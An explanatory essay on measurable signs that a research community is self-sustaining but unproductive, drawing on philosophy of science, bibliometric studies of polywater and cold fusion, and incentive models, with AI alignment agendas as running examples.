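# Signs that a research community has become self-sustaining but unproductive

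## Self-sustaining and unproductive communities, and the five candidate signs

A research community is self-sustaining but unproductive when it keeps attracting people, money, publication outlets and credit while producing few results that survive independent testing or that outsiders can use. Members of a research community share a problem and methods, cite one another, and recruit and train successors. A community is usually much smaller than a discipline. For example, the researchers who test particular genes for a link to depression form a community within psychiatry.

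Funders, students and researchers in neighbouring fields want to recognise an unproductive community early, because they commit money or years before anyone knows how the results will turn out. Judging the research directly is slow, and most of the people competent to do it belong to the community. A warning sign is a measurable feature that an outsider could check instead. The five main candidates are citations that stay inside the group, effects that shrink as studies accumulate, reliance on the group's own journals and meetings, dependence on one funder, and lack of use by other fields. People who fund or join research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, face the same problem of judging early.

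### Four combinations

A research community is self-sustaining if it can keep attracting people, money, outlets and credit whether or not its results hold up. It is unproductive if it yields little over a stated period. The period matters because a field may yield little for thirty years and a great deal afterwards. The two properties are independent, and there are communities with both, either one, or neither.

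Cancer immunotherapy is self-sustaining and productive. *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2025) traced the citations of a 2000 paper on releasing the brakes on the immune system. By 2019 the paper had 2,469 citations, only 11.6% of them from its first five years, and the citing papers came from increasingly distant teams and topics. The research changed cancer treatment and brought Tasuku Honjo and James Allison the 2018 Nobel Prize in medicine.

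The search for candidate genes for depression was self-sustaining and unproductive. Researchers picked genes that seemed biologically relevant, such as the one for the serotonin transporter, and compared people with and without depression. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written in 2013, counted more than 1,500 search hits and almost 200 tested genes, and described the result as "many publications but few robust findings". Much larger samples later showed that the favourite genes had no stronger link to depression than other genes. Researchers kept studying candidate genes anyway, and in 2021 *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder* reported no link in a Pakistani population but recommended studying the same six genes in more detail. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a review from June 2026, was still assessing candidate-gene findings,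 and judged it statistically unlikely that any single common variant would reliably make a large difference to how physical activity affects depression.

Invariant theory, the part of algebra that studies which expressions stay the same when the coordinates change, was productive without being self-sustaining. Its specialists disappeared, but much of what they had found stayed in use under other names. The sociologist Charles Fisher described the theory's death in *The death of a mathematical theory*, but a reviewer of that paper objected that other branches of mathematics had absorbed the essential parts and that only the "symbolic method", a technique of calculation, had been forgotten. Kung and Rota (1984) wrote that the theory, "pronounced dead at the turn of the century", had returned to the forefront of mathematics.

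Research on N-rays was neither self-sustaining nor productive. After the French physicist Prosper-René Blondlot announced this new radiation in 1903, some 120 scientists published about 300 papers on it. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed, and the experimenters still reported seeing the rays. By 1905 nobody outside Blondlot's city of Nancy believed in them.

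### Measuring productivity without the signs

Testing a warning sign requires a measure of productivity that does not already include that sign. If a critic calls certain fields unproductive because outsiders do not cite them, then finding that unproductive fields have few outside citations is no evidence that the sign works, because the result is true by definition.

Medical researchers call this mistake incorporation bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, it arises when the test under study is part of the standard used to judge it, and it makes the test look more accurate than it is. One study discussed there assessed how well X-ray and CT images detect faults in the shunts that drain fluid from the brain. It judged the images against the decision to operate, which clinicians often make using those same images. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke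 syndrome differentiation*, a 2026 review of a method from traditional Chinese medicine, found that the standards for classifying patients included, or might have included, the tongue's appearance. It concluded that no statistical adjustment could make those standards independent of the test.

A related error, diagnostic review bias, occurs when the person applying the standard already knows the test result and searches harder because of it. Similarly, a historian of science who knows that a field had one patron and its own journal may look more closely for failures.

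Two of the five signs are uncomfortably close to the definition of "unproductive". Lack of outside use is nearly the same as one half of the definition, and shrinking effects overlap with the other half, failure to survive independent testing. Researchers could test each sign against the half it doesn't resemble, by checking whether fields that outsiders ignore also fail replication, and whether outsiders later use work from fields with shrinking effects. They could also measure the sign in one decade and productivity in the next.

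Fisher raised a more basic difficulty in a footnote to *The Last Invariant Theorists* (1967). Groups of mathematicians disagree about whether a theory is important or interesting, so an outside judge who uses those criteria is only taking sides, and the argument ends only when one of the groups disappears. This objection is hard to answer for pure mathematics. It is weaker where another laboratory can repeat a measurement or a hospital can adopt a treatment, which is a reason to prefer replication and practical use to opinions about a field's importance.

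### The four inflows

After long observation of a life-sciences laboratory, Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described research as a cycle in 1979. *Variation in Valuation* (Hessels, Franssen and colleagues, 2019) describes its six stages. Money pays for staff and equipment, which produce data. Data support arguments, arguments go into publications, publications earn recognition, and recognition attracts more money. Along the way, researchers accumulate credibility, meaning the ability to go on doing science. Latour and Woolgar distinguished this from credit, which is a reward for past achievements.

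A research community produces its own data and arguments. Someone must be willing to supply the rest of what it needs, which comes down to four inflows: people, money, publication outlets and credit.

Sociologists who study research specialties look first at people. Fisher noted that scientists become aware of the need to create an audience and "a generation of successors" only when their specialty is rising, declining or under attack. In the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) summarised a theory that the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross published in 2005. They proposed that an intellectual movement is more likely to succeed if it has access to funding, jobs and prestige, and to places where its members can have sustained contact with potential recruits. They drew these propositions from case studies, which Frickel acknowledged do not generalise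 by themselves.

A subfield can keep receiving money after researchers stop believing its claims. Kang and colleagues identified biomedical subfields whose citations had dropped abruptly, and found that papers in more than 80% of them acknowledged new grants after the drop. Researchers get credit mostly through citations, which Kang and colleagues call the "operational currency" of biomedical knowledge. Outlets matter because a result that no journal or conference accepts can earn little credit.

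This cycle can continue without true results as long as the people who control jobs, grants and journal space believe the results, or act as if they do. Scepticism from outsiders in those roles works as a check, but the check weakens when the community supplies its own editors, referees and grant reviewers. Research on regenerating the heart with stem cells came close to this condition in the 2000s. According to Kang and colleagues, Piero Anversa and his collaborators sat on the editorial boards of prominent heart journals and on review panels of the US National Institutes of Health while their claims dominated the field. Other laboratories could not replicate the experiments, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers for falsified or fabricated data.

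Few communities are that closed. Hessels and colleagues stress that funding agencies, policy makers, students and the public also influence the cycle. They also found that the cycle differed by field across the four research groups they studied. Journal articles were the main source of recognition in some, while conference contributions or service to the profession mattered a lot in others. Communities in mathematics and geoscience will therefore show different patterns of venues and citations even if both are healthy.

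Productive communities also recruit and raise money, so strong inflows are not a bad sign in themselves. Frickel told Muehlhauser that good ideas are necessary but not sufficient, and that ideas win because their champions build networks and alliances. The example was climate science, where researchers had good data and a theory to explain them but still had to organise against a determined opposition.

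### The five signs

Each sign observes either one of the inflows or the output.

| Sign | What an observer measures | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Citation insularity | How far citations come from and go to members, compared with what the community's size would predict | Inflow of credit |
| Decline effect | Whether reported effects on one question shrink as more studies appear | Output: whether results hold up |
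| Dedicated venues | The share of work in journals, conferences, workshops or forums run mainly by and for the community | Inflow of publication outlets |
| Funder concentration | How far the money comes from a few sources | Inflow of money |
| Lack of outside use | Whether non-members adopt the results in research, products, medicine or policy | Output: whether results are usable |

The correction for size is necessary because a very large community produces most of the literature relevant to its members, who will cite it even if they are quite open to outsiders. Some researchers measure distance instead of membership. For example, Kang and colleagues' diffusion index is the average distance, in topic or in collaboration ties, between a subfield's papers and the papers that cite them.

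An effect size is a standardised measure of how large an effect is. If a therapy lowers scores on a depression questionnaire by 5 points, and scores typically vary by 10 points (one standard deviation), the effect size is 0.5. This lets researchers compare results from questionnaires with different scales. Geneticists often use the odds ratio, which is 1 if a gene variant makes no difference.

A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes from many studies of one question into a single estimate, usually giving more weight to larger studies. It does not always settle that question. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists five meta-analyses of the same variant in the serotonin transporter gene. Their odds ratios range from 1.05 to 1.2, and three of the five were statistically significant.

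The simplest measure of funder concentration is the largest funder's share. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of all funders' shares. A field with ten equal funders scores 0.10. If one funder gives 60% and four others give 10% each, the index is 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40. A field with a single funder scores 1.

Dedicated venues come in very different kinds. Specialists in any subject hold workshops, and cold fusion researchers held them after most physicists had dismissed the idea.

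None of the five signs covers recruitment, although a community needs new members to continue once its founders retire. The signs for credit, outlets and money show how a community supports itself, but a reader has to infer from them that nobody is checking its results. That inference is plausible where insiders control these resources, as in the heart research, but a sole funder may be an exacting critic and a specialised journal may have strict referees. The two signs based on output are more direct, but they overlap with the definition.

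### What a good sign must do

A useful sign is present in most unproductive communities and rare in productive ones. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* defines the standard medical terms for this. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result if the disease is present, and specificity is the probability of a negative result if it is absent. Prevalence is the share of the population that has the disease. Together, these three determine the positive predictive value, which is the probability that someone with a positive result has the disease.

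People easily confuse this last figure with sensitivity. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* gives the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, only about 9% of those with a positive result have it. In repeated studies, most physicians did not know how to do this calculation. It is easier with counts of people, or of communities, than with percentages.

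Take 1,000 research communities and suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% are unproductive. A sign appears in 80% of the unproductive ones and in 30% of the rest. It then flags 80 of the 100 unproductive communities and 270 of the 900 others. Of the 350 flagged communities, 80 are unproductive, which is about 23%. As a formula:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 0.23

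The remaining 270 are false alarms, communities that show the sign but are, or later prove, productive. A funder who closed every flagged programme would close more than three productive ones for each unproductive one. The sign is still informative because its presence raises the probability that a community is unproductive from 10% to 23%, and its absence lowers it to about 3% (20 of 650).

If the sign appeared in every unproductive community, the figure would rise only from 23% to 27%. If it appeared in 10% of productive communities instead of 30%, the figure would rise to 47%. So the most valuable thing to know about any of the five signs is how often productive communities show it, and a collection of famous failures doesn't include that information.

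Combining signs helps less than one might hope. Two signs of this quality would together give 44% if they were independent, but they are unlikely to be. A community with thirty members may have one funder, one workshop and few outside readers simply because it is young and small.

The sign also has to appear early. In the subfields that Kang and colleagues studied, the number of new grants peaked about seven years before citations collapsed, so a sign that appeared only with the collapse would come too late to affect most of the funding. But early signs tend to produce false alarms. Kang and colleagues caution that small, dense networks may be crucial for starting high-risk projects, and such a network looks much like an insular group in the data.

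Finally, a sign should be hard to game. Once grants depend on it, a community can trade citations with a friendly neighbouring field, move its workshop into a larger conference, or pass one donor's money through several intermediaries, all without improving its research. Effects that independent teams measure in large studies are harder to game, and so are products that customers pay for.

### Alignment research and four of its agendas

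Alignment research is a difficult case for all of this, because some of it concerns AI systems more capable than those available when the work was done, and a direct test may have to wait. It is also too varied to judge as one community. An alignment agenda is a line of research with its own approach to making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and four agendas serve as running examples:

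- Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what computations its internal parts carry out.
- Agent foundations uses mathematics and decision theory to study idealised agents, including what it means for a system to have goals and to reason well about the world and itself.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce the outputs that people prefer, usually by way of a second model that has learned to predict their preferences.
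- Adversarial robustness aims at models that keep behaving correctly when someone deliberately designs inputs to make them fail.

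## What theories of scientific progress say to look for

Philosophers and scientists have proposed several criteria for telling healthy research from failing research. Most were judging theories or methods rather than communities, but their arguments give reasons to expect some of the five signs to work, and much less reason to trust others.

### Novel predictions

The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged research by whether it predicts new facts. On his account, scientists work within a research programme, a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims, and rarely test a theory by itself. They surround this core with a "protective belt" of further assumptions, which they adjust when observations disagree. For example, when a planet strayed from its expected path, Newtonian astronomers kept the law of gravitation and looked for an unknown planet that might be pulling it off course.

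Any programme can protect its core in this way, so Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, asked what each adjustment achieves. An adjustment is theoretically progressive if the new theory predicts something the old one gave no reason to expect. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions also come true. A programme that fails either condition is degenerating. Such a programme may only explain surprises after they occur, or it may make new predictions that all turn out to be wrong.

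In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) contrasted Newton's programme with Marxism. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it did, after both men had died. Marxists predicted that workers would become absolutely poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. Both predictions failed, and Marxists then devised theories to explain why.

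On this view, contrary observations are weak evidence against a research programme, because every programme has them. Newton's theory could not fully explain the moon's motion when he published it. Astronomers accepted Mercury's orbit as an anomaly for 85 years before treating it as a refutation of the theory. A funder who looked only at failed tests would have abandoned Newtonian physics while it was still producing discoveries.

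### The missing time limit

Lakatos's criterion sets no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme. In 1970 the philosopher Paul Feyerabend pointed out that a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to enter a long period of success. He concluded that without a deadline, Lakatos's standards had no practical force and were only a "verbal ornament". But if it is reasonable to wait until the deadline, it is hard to see why waiting a little longer would be unreasonable. Lakatos had rejected the rule that one failed test refutes a theory because it was too hasty, and any deadline is open to much the same objection.

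Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do. Lakatos thought researchers could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they admitted its poor record and didn't hide the risk from themselves. He also wanted a public record of how rival programmes were doing. He thought journal editors should refuse papers from people who stick to a degenerating programme, and research foundations should refuse them money.

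This reply works for a researcher choosing what to study, but it doesn't help a funder. Lakatos also wanted critics to treat young programmes leniently, because they may need decades before they predict anything new. A funder has to decide whether a programme with no successful predictions is young or degenerating, and the criterion doesn't distinguish the two. Lakatos admitted that such decisions take common sense and that there must be a way to appeal against them.

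A funder choosing between two programmes on the same question can avoid part of the problem by supporting the one with the better record, without setting a deadline for either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that a prediction counts as novel only if no rival programme also makes it, so the criterion suits this use. The entry also notes that degeneration is a matter of degree and that programmes sometimes recover. Feyerabend's objection still applies in full to a community with no rival working on its question.

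### Isolation from other fields

In a 1978 article on astrology, the philosopher Paul Thagard added the community's behaviour to the criterion. According to *Paul Thagard's Demarcation Criteria*, he called a theory pseudoscientific if it has long made less progress than its competitors and faces many more unsolved problems, while its adherents make little effort to solve them, don't compare the theory with alternatives, and are selective about evidence. A theory can therefore be scientific in one century and pseudoscientific in another. Ten years later, Thagard replaced this definition with a list of features that pseudosciences usually have, such as theories that are neither simple nor unified.

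In *What Is Pseudoscience?*, Bunge (1984) gave more weight to isolation. He listed twelve conditions that together make a field a pseudoscience. One is that the field learns little or nothing from other fields and contributes little or nothing to them. Another is that no genuine field overlaps with it, so none can control or enrich it. His main example was parapsychology, whose practitioners made no use of physics or physiology and asked critics to judge their evidence on its own merits.

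Bunge thought a hypothesis deserves investigation only if it fits with several others, because people can explain any single observation in several ways. Researchers in an isolated field lose that check, because researchers in neighbouring fields, who would notice a conflict with established results, have no reason to read their work.

This is the clearest theoretical argument for two of the five signs, citation insularity and lack of outside use. But Bunge was writing about shared ideas and methods, which citations record imperfectly, and a field has to meet all twelve conditions, while isolation concerns only two of them. A community may also cite plenty of mathematics and psychology while no mathematician or psychologist cites it, so an observer should measure references to outsiders separately from citations by them.

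Bunge also set a time limit, though few funders can wait that long. He thought critics should judge new ideas with some caution, because they can look like pseudoscience at first, but should denounce an idea that has not become a full part of science after about half a century.

### Symptoms of pathological science

The chemist Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate, approached the problem from the laboratory. In a 1953 talk he described "pathological science", in which honest researchers fool themselves, and gave it six symptoms:

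- A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and a stronger cause does not produce a larger one.
- The effect stays close to the limit of detection, or researchers need very many measurements to see it.
- The researchers claim great accuracy.
- They propose fantastic theories that conflict with experience.
- They answer criticism with excuses made up on the spot.
- The ratio of supporters to critics rises to about 50% and then falls gradually towards nothing.

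Rousseau (1992), in *Case Studies in Pathological Science*, condensed the list to two characteristics, an effect at the edge of detectability and a readiness to disregard established theory. The third characteristic he added, and considered the most important, is that the researchers avoid the experiment that could prove them wrong. They work instead on variants of the phenomenon or on measuring it to another decimal place. If someone else does the decisive experiment, they reject the result.

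One of his cases was a French laboratory that claimed in 1988 that an allergen still affected white blood cells after as many as 120 successive tenfold dilutions, when no molecule of it could be left. Affected cells should also release histamine, but the researchers could not find any histamine at high dilutions, so they set those measurements aside and counted stained cells by eye instead. The editor of *Nature* and two other investigators then arranged a test in which the people counting did not know which samples had received the allergen, and the effect disappeared.

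Rousseau's addition concerns an experiment that members choose not to do. None of the five signs captures this, because an outsider needs to know the subject well to identify the missing experiment. Effects at the edge of detectability are easier to connect with a sign, because if chance and selective reporting produce an effect, larger and more careful studies will usually find a smaller one (the decline effect).

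Langmuir and Rousseau both drew their lists from famous failures, but some successful research also pursues barely detectable effects. Physicists spent decades looking for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space, before detecting them in 2015.

*Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (2017), by Harry Collins, Andrew Bartlett and Luis Reyes-Galindo, examines physicists outside the mainstream who run their own organisations, meetings and publication outlets. Mainstream physicists argue in order to reach a consensus, whereas the fringe groups value dissent so highly that many incompatible theories exist side by side. The paper recommends that governments rely on the mainstream consensus, but it does not claim that sociologists can prove the fringe wrong. The study gives some support to treating dedicated venues as a sign. It also suggests that citation insularity is a weaker sign, because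 members who each defend a private theory may have little reason to cite one another.

### How a community can grow without producing

All of these criteria describe a failing field from the outside. Two mathematical models explain how sensible rewards can create one.

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath published theirs in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). It contains 100 laboratories, which test hypotheses of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a statistical power W, the probability that it detects an effect that exists, and a level of effort e between 1 and 100. Its false-positive rate is

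α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. The laboratories start with power W = 0.8 and effort e = 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5% (0.8 / 16). At that effort, a laboratory starts a new study in about 62% of rounds. With the minimum effort of 1, it starts one in every round, but its false-positive rate is 67% (0.8 / 1.2).

Suppose journals publish only positive results. The careful laboratory gets a positive result from 12.5% of its studies, which gives it about 0.08 papers per round, and 36% of those papers are wrong. The careless laboratory gets a positive result from 68% of its studies, which gives it 0.68 papers per round, almost nine times as many, and 88% of them are wrong.

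In each round of Smaldino and McElreath's model, an old laboratory closes, and one with many publications founds a successor that copies its methods with small random changes. Careless laboratories publish more, so they have more successors, and average effort falls to the minimum. Selection causes this decline even if nobody cheats or understands what is happening. When Smaldino and McElreath added replication studies and a heavy penalty for laboratories whose findings failed to replicate, the decline slowed but did not stop.

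The result depends on the assumption that rewards come only from publications and replications. The model leaves out people such as engineers and doctors who need the results to be true, so laboratories gain nothing from producing work those people can rely on. This is a reason to check whether anyone outside a field uses its results. The model also predicts that many initial effects will shrink when someone repeats the study.

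Researchers in the second model respond deliberately to incentives. Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026), in *Academic Bubbles*, imagine fields with at most one active topic each. A researcher can work on the active topic or search for a new one. Work on the active topic earns citations whatever the topic turns out to be worth, while searching earns nothing. A bubble then forms in three steps:

1. A promising topic appears and everyone works on it.
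2. Bad news arrives, and the topic is now more likely to be worthless than valuable. Society would be better off if everyone left.
3. If the career rewards for citations are above a certain threshold, researchers stay until the topic has run its course.

Without career rewards, everyone leaves a topic as soon as news arrives that it isn't valuable. But removing those rewards can make matters worse. If society rewards researchers only when a topic proves valuable, they bear a lot of risk and are tempted to let others do the work, so too few people may do research at all. Citations reduce that risk by rewarding researchers even when a topic fails. In some versions of the model, the best available arrangement rewards work on doubtful topics because otherwise nobody would work on good ones. A bubble therefore doesn't prove that a funder has made a mistake.

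Lowery and colleagues tested the model on 857,025 papers about human genes from 1980 to 2018. They judged each gene's importance by the number of diseases linked to it in genome-wide studies, which scan all genes without favouring popular ones. Papers on less-studied genes received 0.2 fewer citations a year than papers on similarly important but more-studied genes. The average across all papers was 2.85 citations a year. Senior researchers and those employed directly by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose careers depend less on citations, worked on less-studied genes.

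The difference of 0.2 is small, and popular genes may matter in ways that disease links don't capture. Lowery and colleagues therefore also used the fact that human genes with a counterpart in mice are easier to study. The result was in the same direction, but the penalty was about 7 to 11 citations, which seems too large compared with that average. Having a mouse counterpart may increase citations for other reasons, such as allowing better experiments.

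In the model of careless laboratories, published findings are false, and their effects shrink in later studies. In the bubble model, researchers may publish findings that are true but unimportant, so the effects need not shrink. Use of research outside its field can also be a misleading sign of its value. Papers on heavily studied genes received more citations from clinical studies but fewer from companies' patents, so clinical researchers may have been following the crowd.

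The models share the premise that publishing serves careers as well as knowledge. *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* (Trueblood, Allison and colleagues, 2025) describes these two goals as often misaligned. As a remedy, Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, propose rewarding researchers for exploring newer ideas as well as for being cited. They found that measures of novelty are correlated with measures of impact but distinct from them.

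### How communities decide that research has failed

Communities seldom announce that a line of research has failed. Lehmann, Borggräfe and Gläser (2022), in *The Challenges of Identifying Significant Epistemic Failure in Science*, describe how the judgement emerges from many separate decisions. Editors and referees reject manuscripts. After publication, other researchers may dispute a claim or demand its retraction, but most often they don't use it.

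Researchers may or may not agree that their own line of work has failed. Joseph Weber reported in the 1960s and 1970s that he had detected gravitational waves. Other physicists expected such waves to exist but thought his apparatus far too insensitive to detect them. They soon marginalised his work, but he remained convinced. Max Delbrück, by contrast, spent years looking for a biological version of complementarity, the principle in quantum physics that two incompatible descriptions can both be necessary. He hoped to find it in the way living things reproduce. When Watson and Crick used the structure of DNA to explain reproduction chemically in 1953, he and his colleagues accepted that his search had failed there.

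Failed projects are hard to find in the records. Lehmann and colleagues looked for them among 4,367 completed projects funded by European Research Council and NIH programmes that support risky research. They searched for projects with three or fewer publications and, after checking several databases and the researchers' own publication lists, found 30 candidates (0.7%). It is unlikely that more than 99% of these risky projects succeeded. Researchers whose original idea fails usually find something else to publish, so a steady output of papers is weak evidence that a programme is achieving its goals.

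The work of Lehmann and colleagues also weakens the case for treating a lack of outside use as a sign that a community is unproductive. They left ignored papers out of their study because researchers ignore sound results as well as unsound ones. Some papers go unread for years before the field is ready to use them. A result that nobody has found useful so far may still be correct.

### How much support each sign has

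| Sign | Support from theory | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Citation insularity | Bunge: isolated fields have no neighbours to correct them | Isolation is only part of a longer list of conditions |
| Decline effect | Langmuir and Rousseau on barely detectable effects; Smaldino and McElreath on careless laboratories | Misses research that is true but unimportant |
| Dedicated venues | Collins and colleagues on the separate outlets of fringe physicists | Productive specialists have their own venues too |
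| Funder concentration | Very little | Theories of science bubbles concern a different kind of concentration |
| Lack of outside use | Bunge on fields that contribute nothing; the absence of users in Smaldino and McElreath's model | Outsiders may ignore sound work or follow a crowd |

Following Lakatos's advice might also create dedicated venues as a side effect. If editors refuse papers from a degenerating programme, its members have to found their own journal or give up. Members of a good programme face the same choice if editors wrongly refuse their papers, so a separate journal is evidence that the community has split from the mainstream, but not of which side was right.

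Writers who compare science to financial markets come closest to a theory of funder concentration. *Research funding has become prone to bubble formation* (2013) describes the danger as too much money going to too few topics while researchers all chase the same fashions. In *Overhyped and concentrated investments in research funding are leading to unsustainable science*, Budtz Pedersen (2014) gives the example of very large investments in neuroscience, which may take money and new ideas away from other research.

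A topic's share of all research money is different from funder concentration, which depends on each funder's share of the topic's money. One can be high while the other is low. A fashionable topic might receive a tenth of a country's research budget, split equally among 40 agencies, and its funder concentration on the Herfindahl index would be only 0.025. A small topic with one funder scores 1 even if it receives almost no money. None of these theories explains why one funder would check the work less well than 40 funders that copy one another.

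### Counting predictions

Successful novel prediction, which Lakatos thought central, would be a natural addition to the five signs. According to Lakatos, logical analysis can show at once whether a theory predicts anything new, but finding out whether the predictions are true may take indefinitely long. An observer could therefore record how often a community makes dated predictions that someone could check within, say, five years, and treat a decade without any as a warning sign.

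But just counting successes would be misleading. Lakatos thought a few stunning predictions outweigh any number of trivial ones, and people can disagree about whether a fact is new. Easy predictions are a particular problem in fields that rely on statistics. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whom Lakatos cites, observed that better measurements make a physical theory harder to confirm, because physicists predict a definite value and more precise instruments reveal smaller errors in that prediction. Psychologists often predict only that two groups will differ. Since almost any two groups differ slightly, a large enough study will nearly always find a difference, and a theory that also predicts which group will score higher has about an even chance of being right by luck.

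It would help to weight each prediction by how surprising it is. Before the test, members of the community state a probability p and informed outsiders state a probability q. The prediction scores log₂(p/q) points if it comes true and log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it does not. If members say 80% and outsiders say 10%, success scores log₂ 8 = 3 points and failure loses about 2.2. If both say 90%, the prediction scores zero either way. A community with a positive total over many predictions knows something that outsiders do not.

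Such a score would be harder to game than a citation count, but members could still raise it by choosing questions that outsiders merely lack the information to answer, such as the exact output of the members' own software. Letting rivals choose some of the questions would reduce this problem. The score is harder to apply to pure mathematics, because a theorem is not a forecast. Lakatos believed that the distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes applies to mathematics too, but his definitions of novel facts and their confirmation do not carry over directly. Agent foundations could therefore get a low score simply because it makes few testable predictions.

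## Polywater, cold fusion and successful fields measured after the fact

Some researchers have looked for signs of failure in fields whose outcome they already knew. Most of this evidence comes from two notorious failures, polywater and cold fusion, with a handful of successful fields for comparison.

Polywater was supposedly a new form of water. In 1962 the Soviet chemists Nikolai Fedyakin and Boris Deryagin reported that water condensed in very thin tubes had unusual properties. Few Western scientists noticed until 1969, when an American group announced that it had confirmed the discovery. Hundreds of papers followed before chemists concluded that impurities explained the results.

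Cold fusion began in March 1989, when the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, using heavy water and a palladium electrode. Most laboratories that tried to reproduce their results failed, and within months most physicists had rejected the claim. A small community still works on cold fusion.

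### Six indicators of a failed burst

An "information epidemic" is a sudden burst of publications set off by an exciting result. Some create a lasting specialty and others die out. In *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, Ackermann (2006) collected six features that earlier writers had associated with failed epidemics. Ackermann looked for them in 299 papers on polywater (1962–1974) and 909 on cold fusion (1989–2001), all from journals in the Science Citation Index, and compared the results with averages for the whole index where those averages existed.

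| Proposed indicator | Polywater | Cold fusion | Distinctive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or a few founding papers | Five | Two | Yes |
| Rapid rise and fall in the number of authors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several disciplines involved | Largest subject category has 33% of papers | Largest has about 40% | Yes, with doubts |
| Rapid rise and fall in the number of papers | 14 in 1968, 94 in 1971, 4 in 1974 | 239 in 1990, 17 in 2001 | Yes |
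| Most papers in journals that publish quickly | In 3 of 13 years | Never | Perhaps |
| More authors per paper than average | In 3 of 13 years | In 5 of 13 years | No |

The four distinctive indicators are weaker than they seem. Ackermann called the first "almost tautological", because a burst needs something to set it off. The numbers of authors and papers rise and fall together, so Ackermann suggested counting only the papers. The finding about disciplines has no real benchmark. Ackermann only assumed that in ordinary science one discipline accounts for at least half of the papers, and considered the indicator's usefulness "still in doubt". The largest category for polywater was "multidisciplinary sciences", a label for journals such as *Nature* rather than a discipline.

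That leaves one firm indicator, the rise and fall in the number of papers, which resembles the last of Langmuir's symptoms. Nobody can observe the fall until it happens, and the rise doesn't distinguish failure from success. Ackermann compared the two failures with average journals, not with bursts that succeeded. An earlier study that Ackermann cites examined papers on pulsars from 1968 and 1969, just after astronomers discovered these stars, and identified founding papers, quick publication and a growing number of authors per paper. The first two years of polywater's boom would have looked much the same to an observer at the time.

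The indicator also detects the wrong kind of failure, since a self-sustaining community does not collapse. Polywater research ended twelve years after it began, so it belongs with N-rays among the fields that were neither self-sustaining nor productive. Cold fusion is a better example of an unproductive community that persists. Ackermann had to pick an arbitrary end date, 2001, because new papers were still appearing.

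Polywater and cold fusion both attracted people from many fields at first, which counts somewhat against citation insularity as an early sign. The range of fields then narrowed for cold fusion. By Ackermann's counts, journals of nuclear science and technology published 16% of the papers in 1989, 49% in 1990 and 53% from 1998 to 2001. Chemists and general physicists seem to have left as the claim lost credibility. If so, isolation was a result of failure, and an observer looking for it in 1989 would not have found it.

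An earlier study of polywater came closer to measuring insularity directly. Ackermann (2005), in *Bibliometrics of a controversial scientific literature*, counted how often authors cited their own work and how many publications nobody cited. Neither made a significant difference to the publication and citation figures. Self-citation, the crudest way of inflating a field's citations, therefore doesn't explain those figures. The field could still have been insular, because members of a closed group can cite one another constantly without citing themselves.

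### Collaboration in eight fields

A different approach is to ask who works with whom. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, compared seven successful fields with cold fusion. They linked any two people who had ever written a paper together in the field, and found that the number of links grows as a power of the number of authors:

links = A × (authors)^α

Here A is a constant and α is the densification exponent. If α is 1, links and authors grow at the same rate and the average number of co-authors stays the same. If α is greater than 1, the network becomes denser as it grows. Doubling the number of authors multiplies the links by 2^α and the links per author by 2^(α − 1).

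For cold fusion α is 0.99, so each doubling of the number of authors reduces the links per author by 0.7% (2^(−0.01) ≈ 0.993). For string theory α is 1.36, so each doubling adds 28% (2^0.36 ≈ 1.28). If both fields doubled four times, from 100 authors to 1,600, the average string theorist would have 2.7 times as many co-authors, while the average cold fusion researcher would have about 3% fewer.

| Field | Authors | Exponent α | Change in links per author when authors double |
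|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 3,410 | 1.38 | +30% |
| String theory | 25,022 | 1.36 | +28% |
| Quantum computing | 7,518 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Cosmic strings | 2,292 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 25,464 | 1.17 | +13% |
| Scrapie and prions | 14,620 | 1.12 | +9% |
| H5N1 influenza | 1,281 | 1.05 | +4% |
| Cold fusion | 1,637 | 0.99 | −1% |

Teams that never mix should produce an exponent of 1. Suppose a field has 25 separate teams of four. Each team contains six pairs, which makes 150 links for 100 authors, or 1.5 links per author. Another 25 teams would double both numbers and leave the average at 1.5. With string theory's exponent, the same 200 authors would have about 385 links instead of 300. If teams stayed the same size, the extra 85 could only come from people who worked with more than one team.

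This also explains how Bettencourt and Kaiser's result fits with Ackermann's. Cold fusion papers had a typical number of authors, but the teams seldom worked together. The community was more a collection of small groups than a closed circle, rather like the fringe physicists who each defend a private theory.

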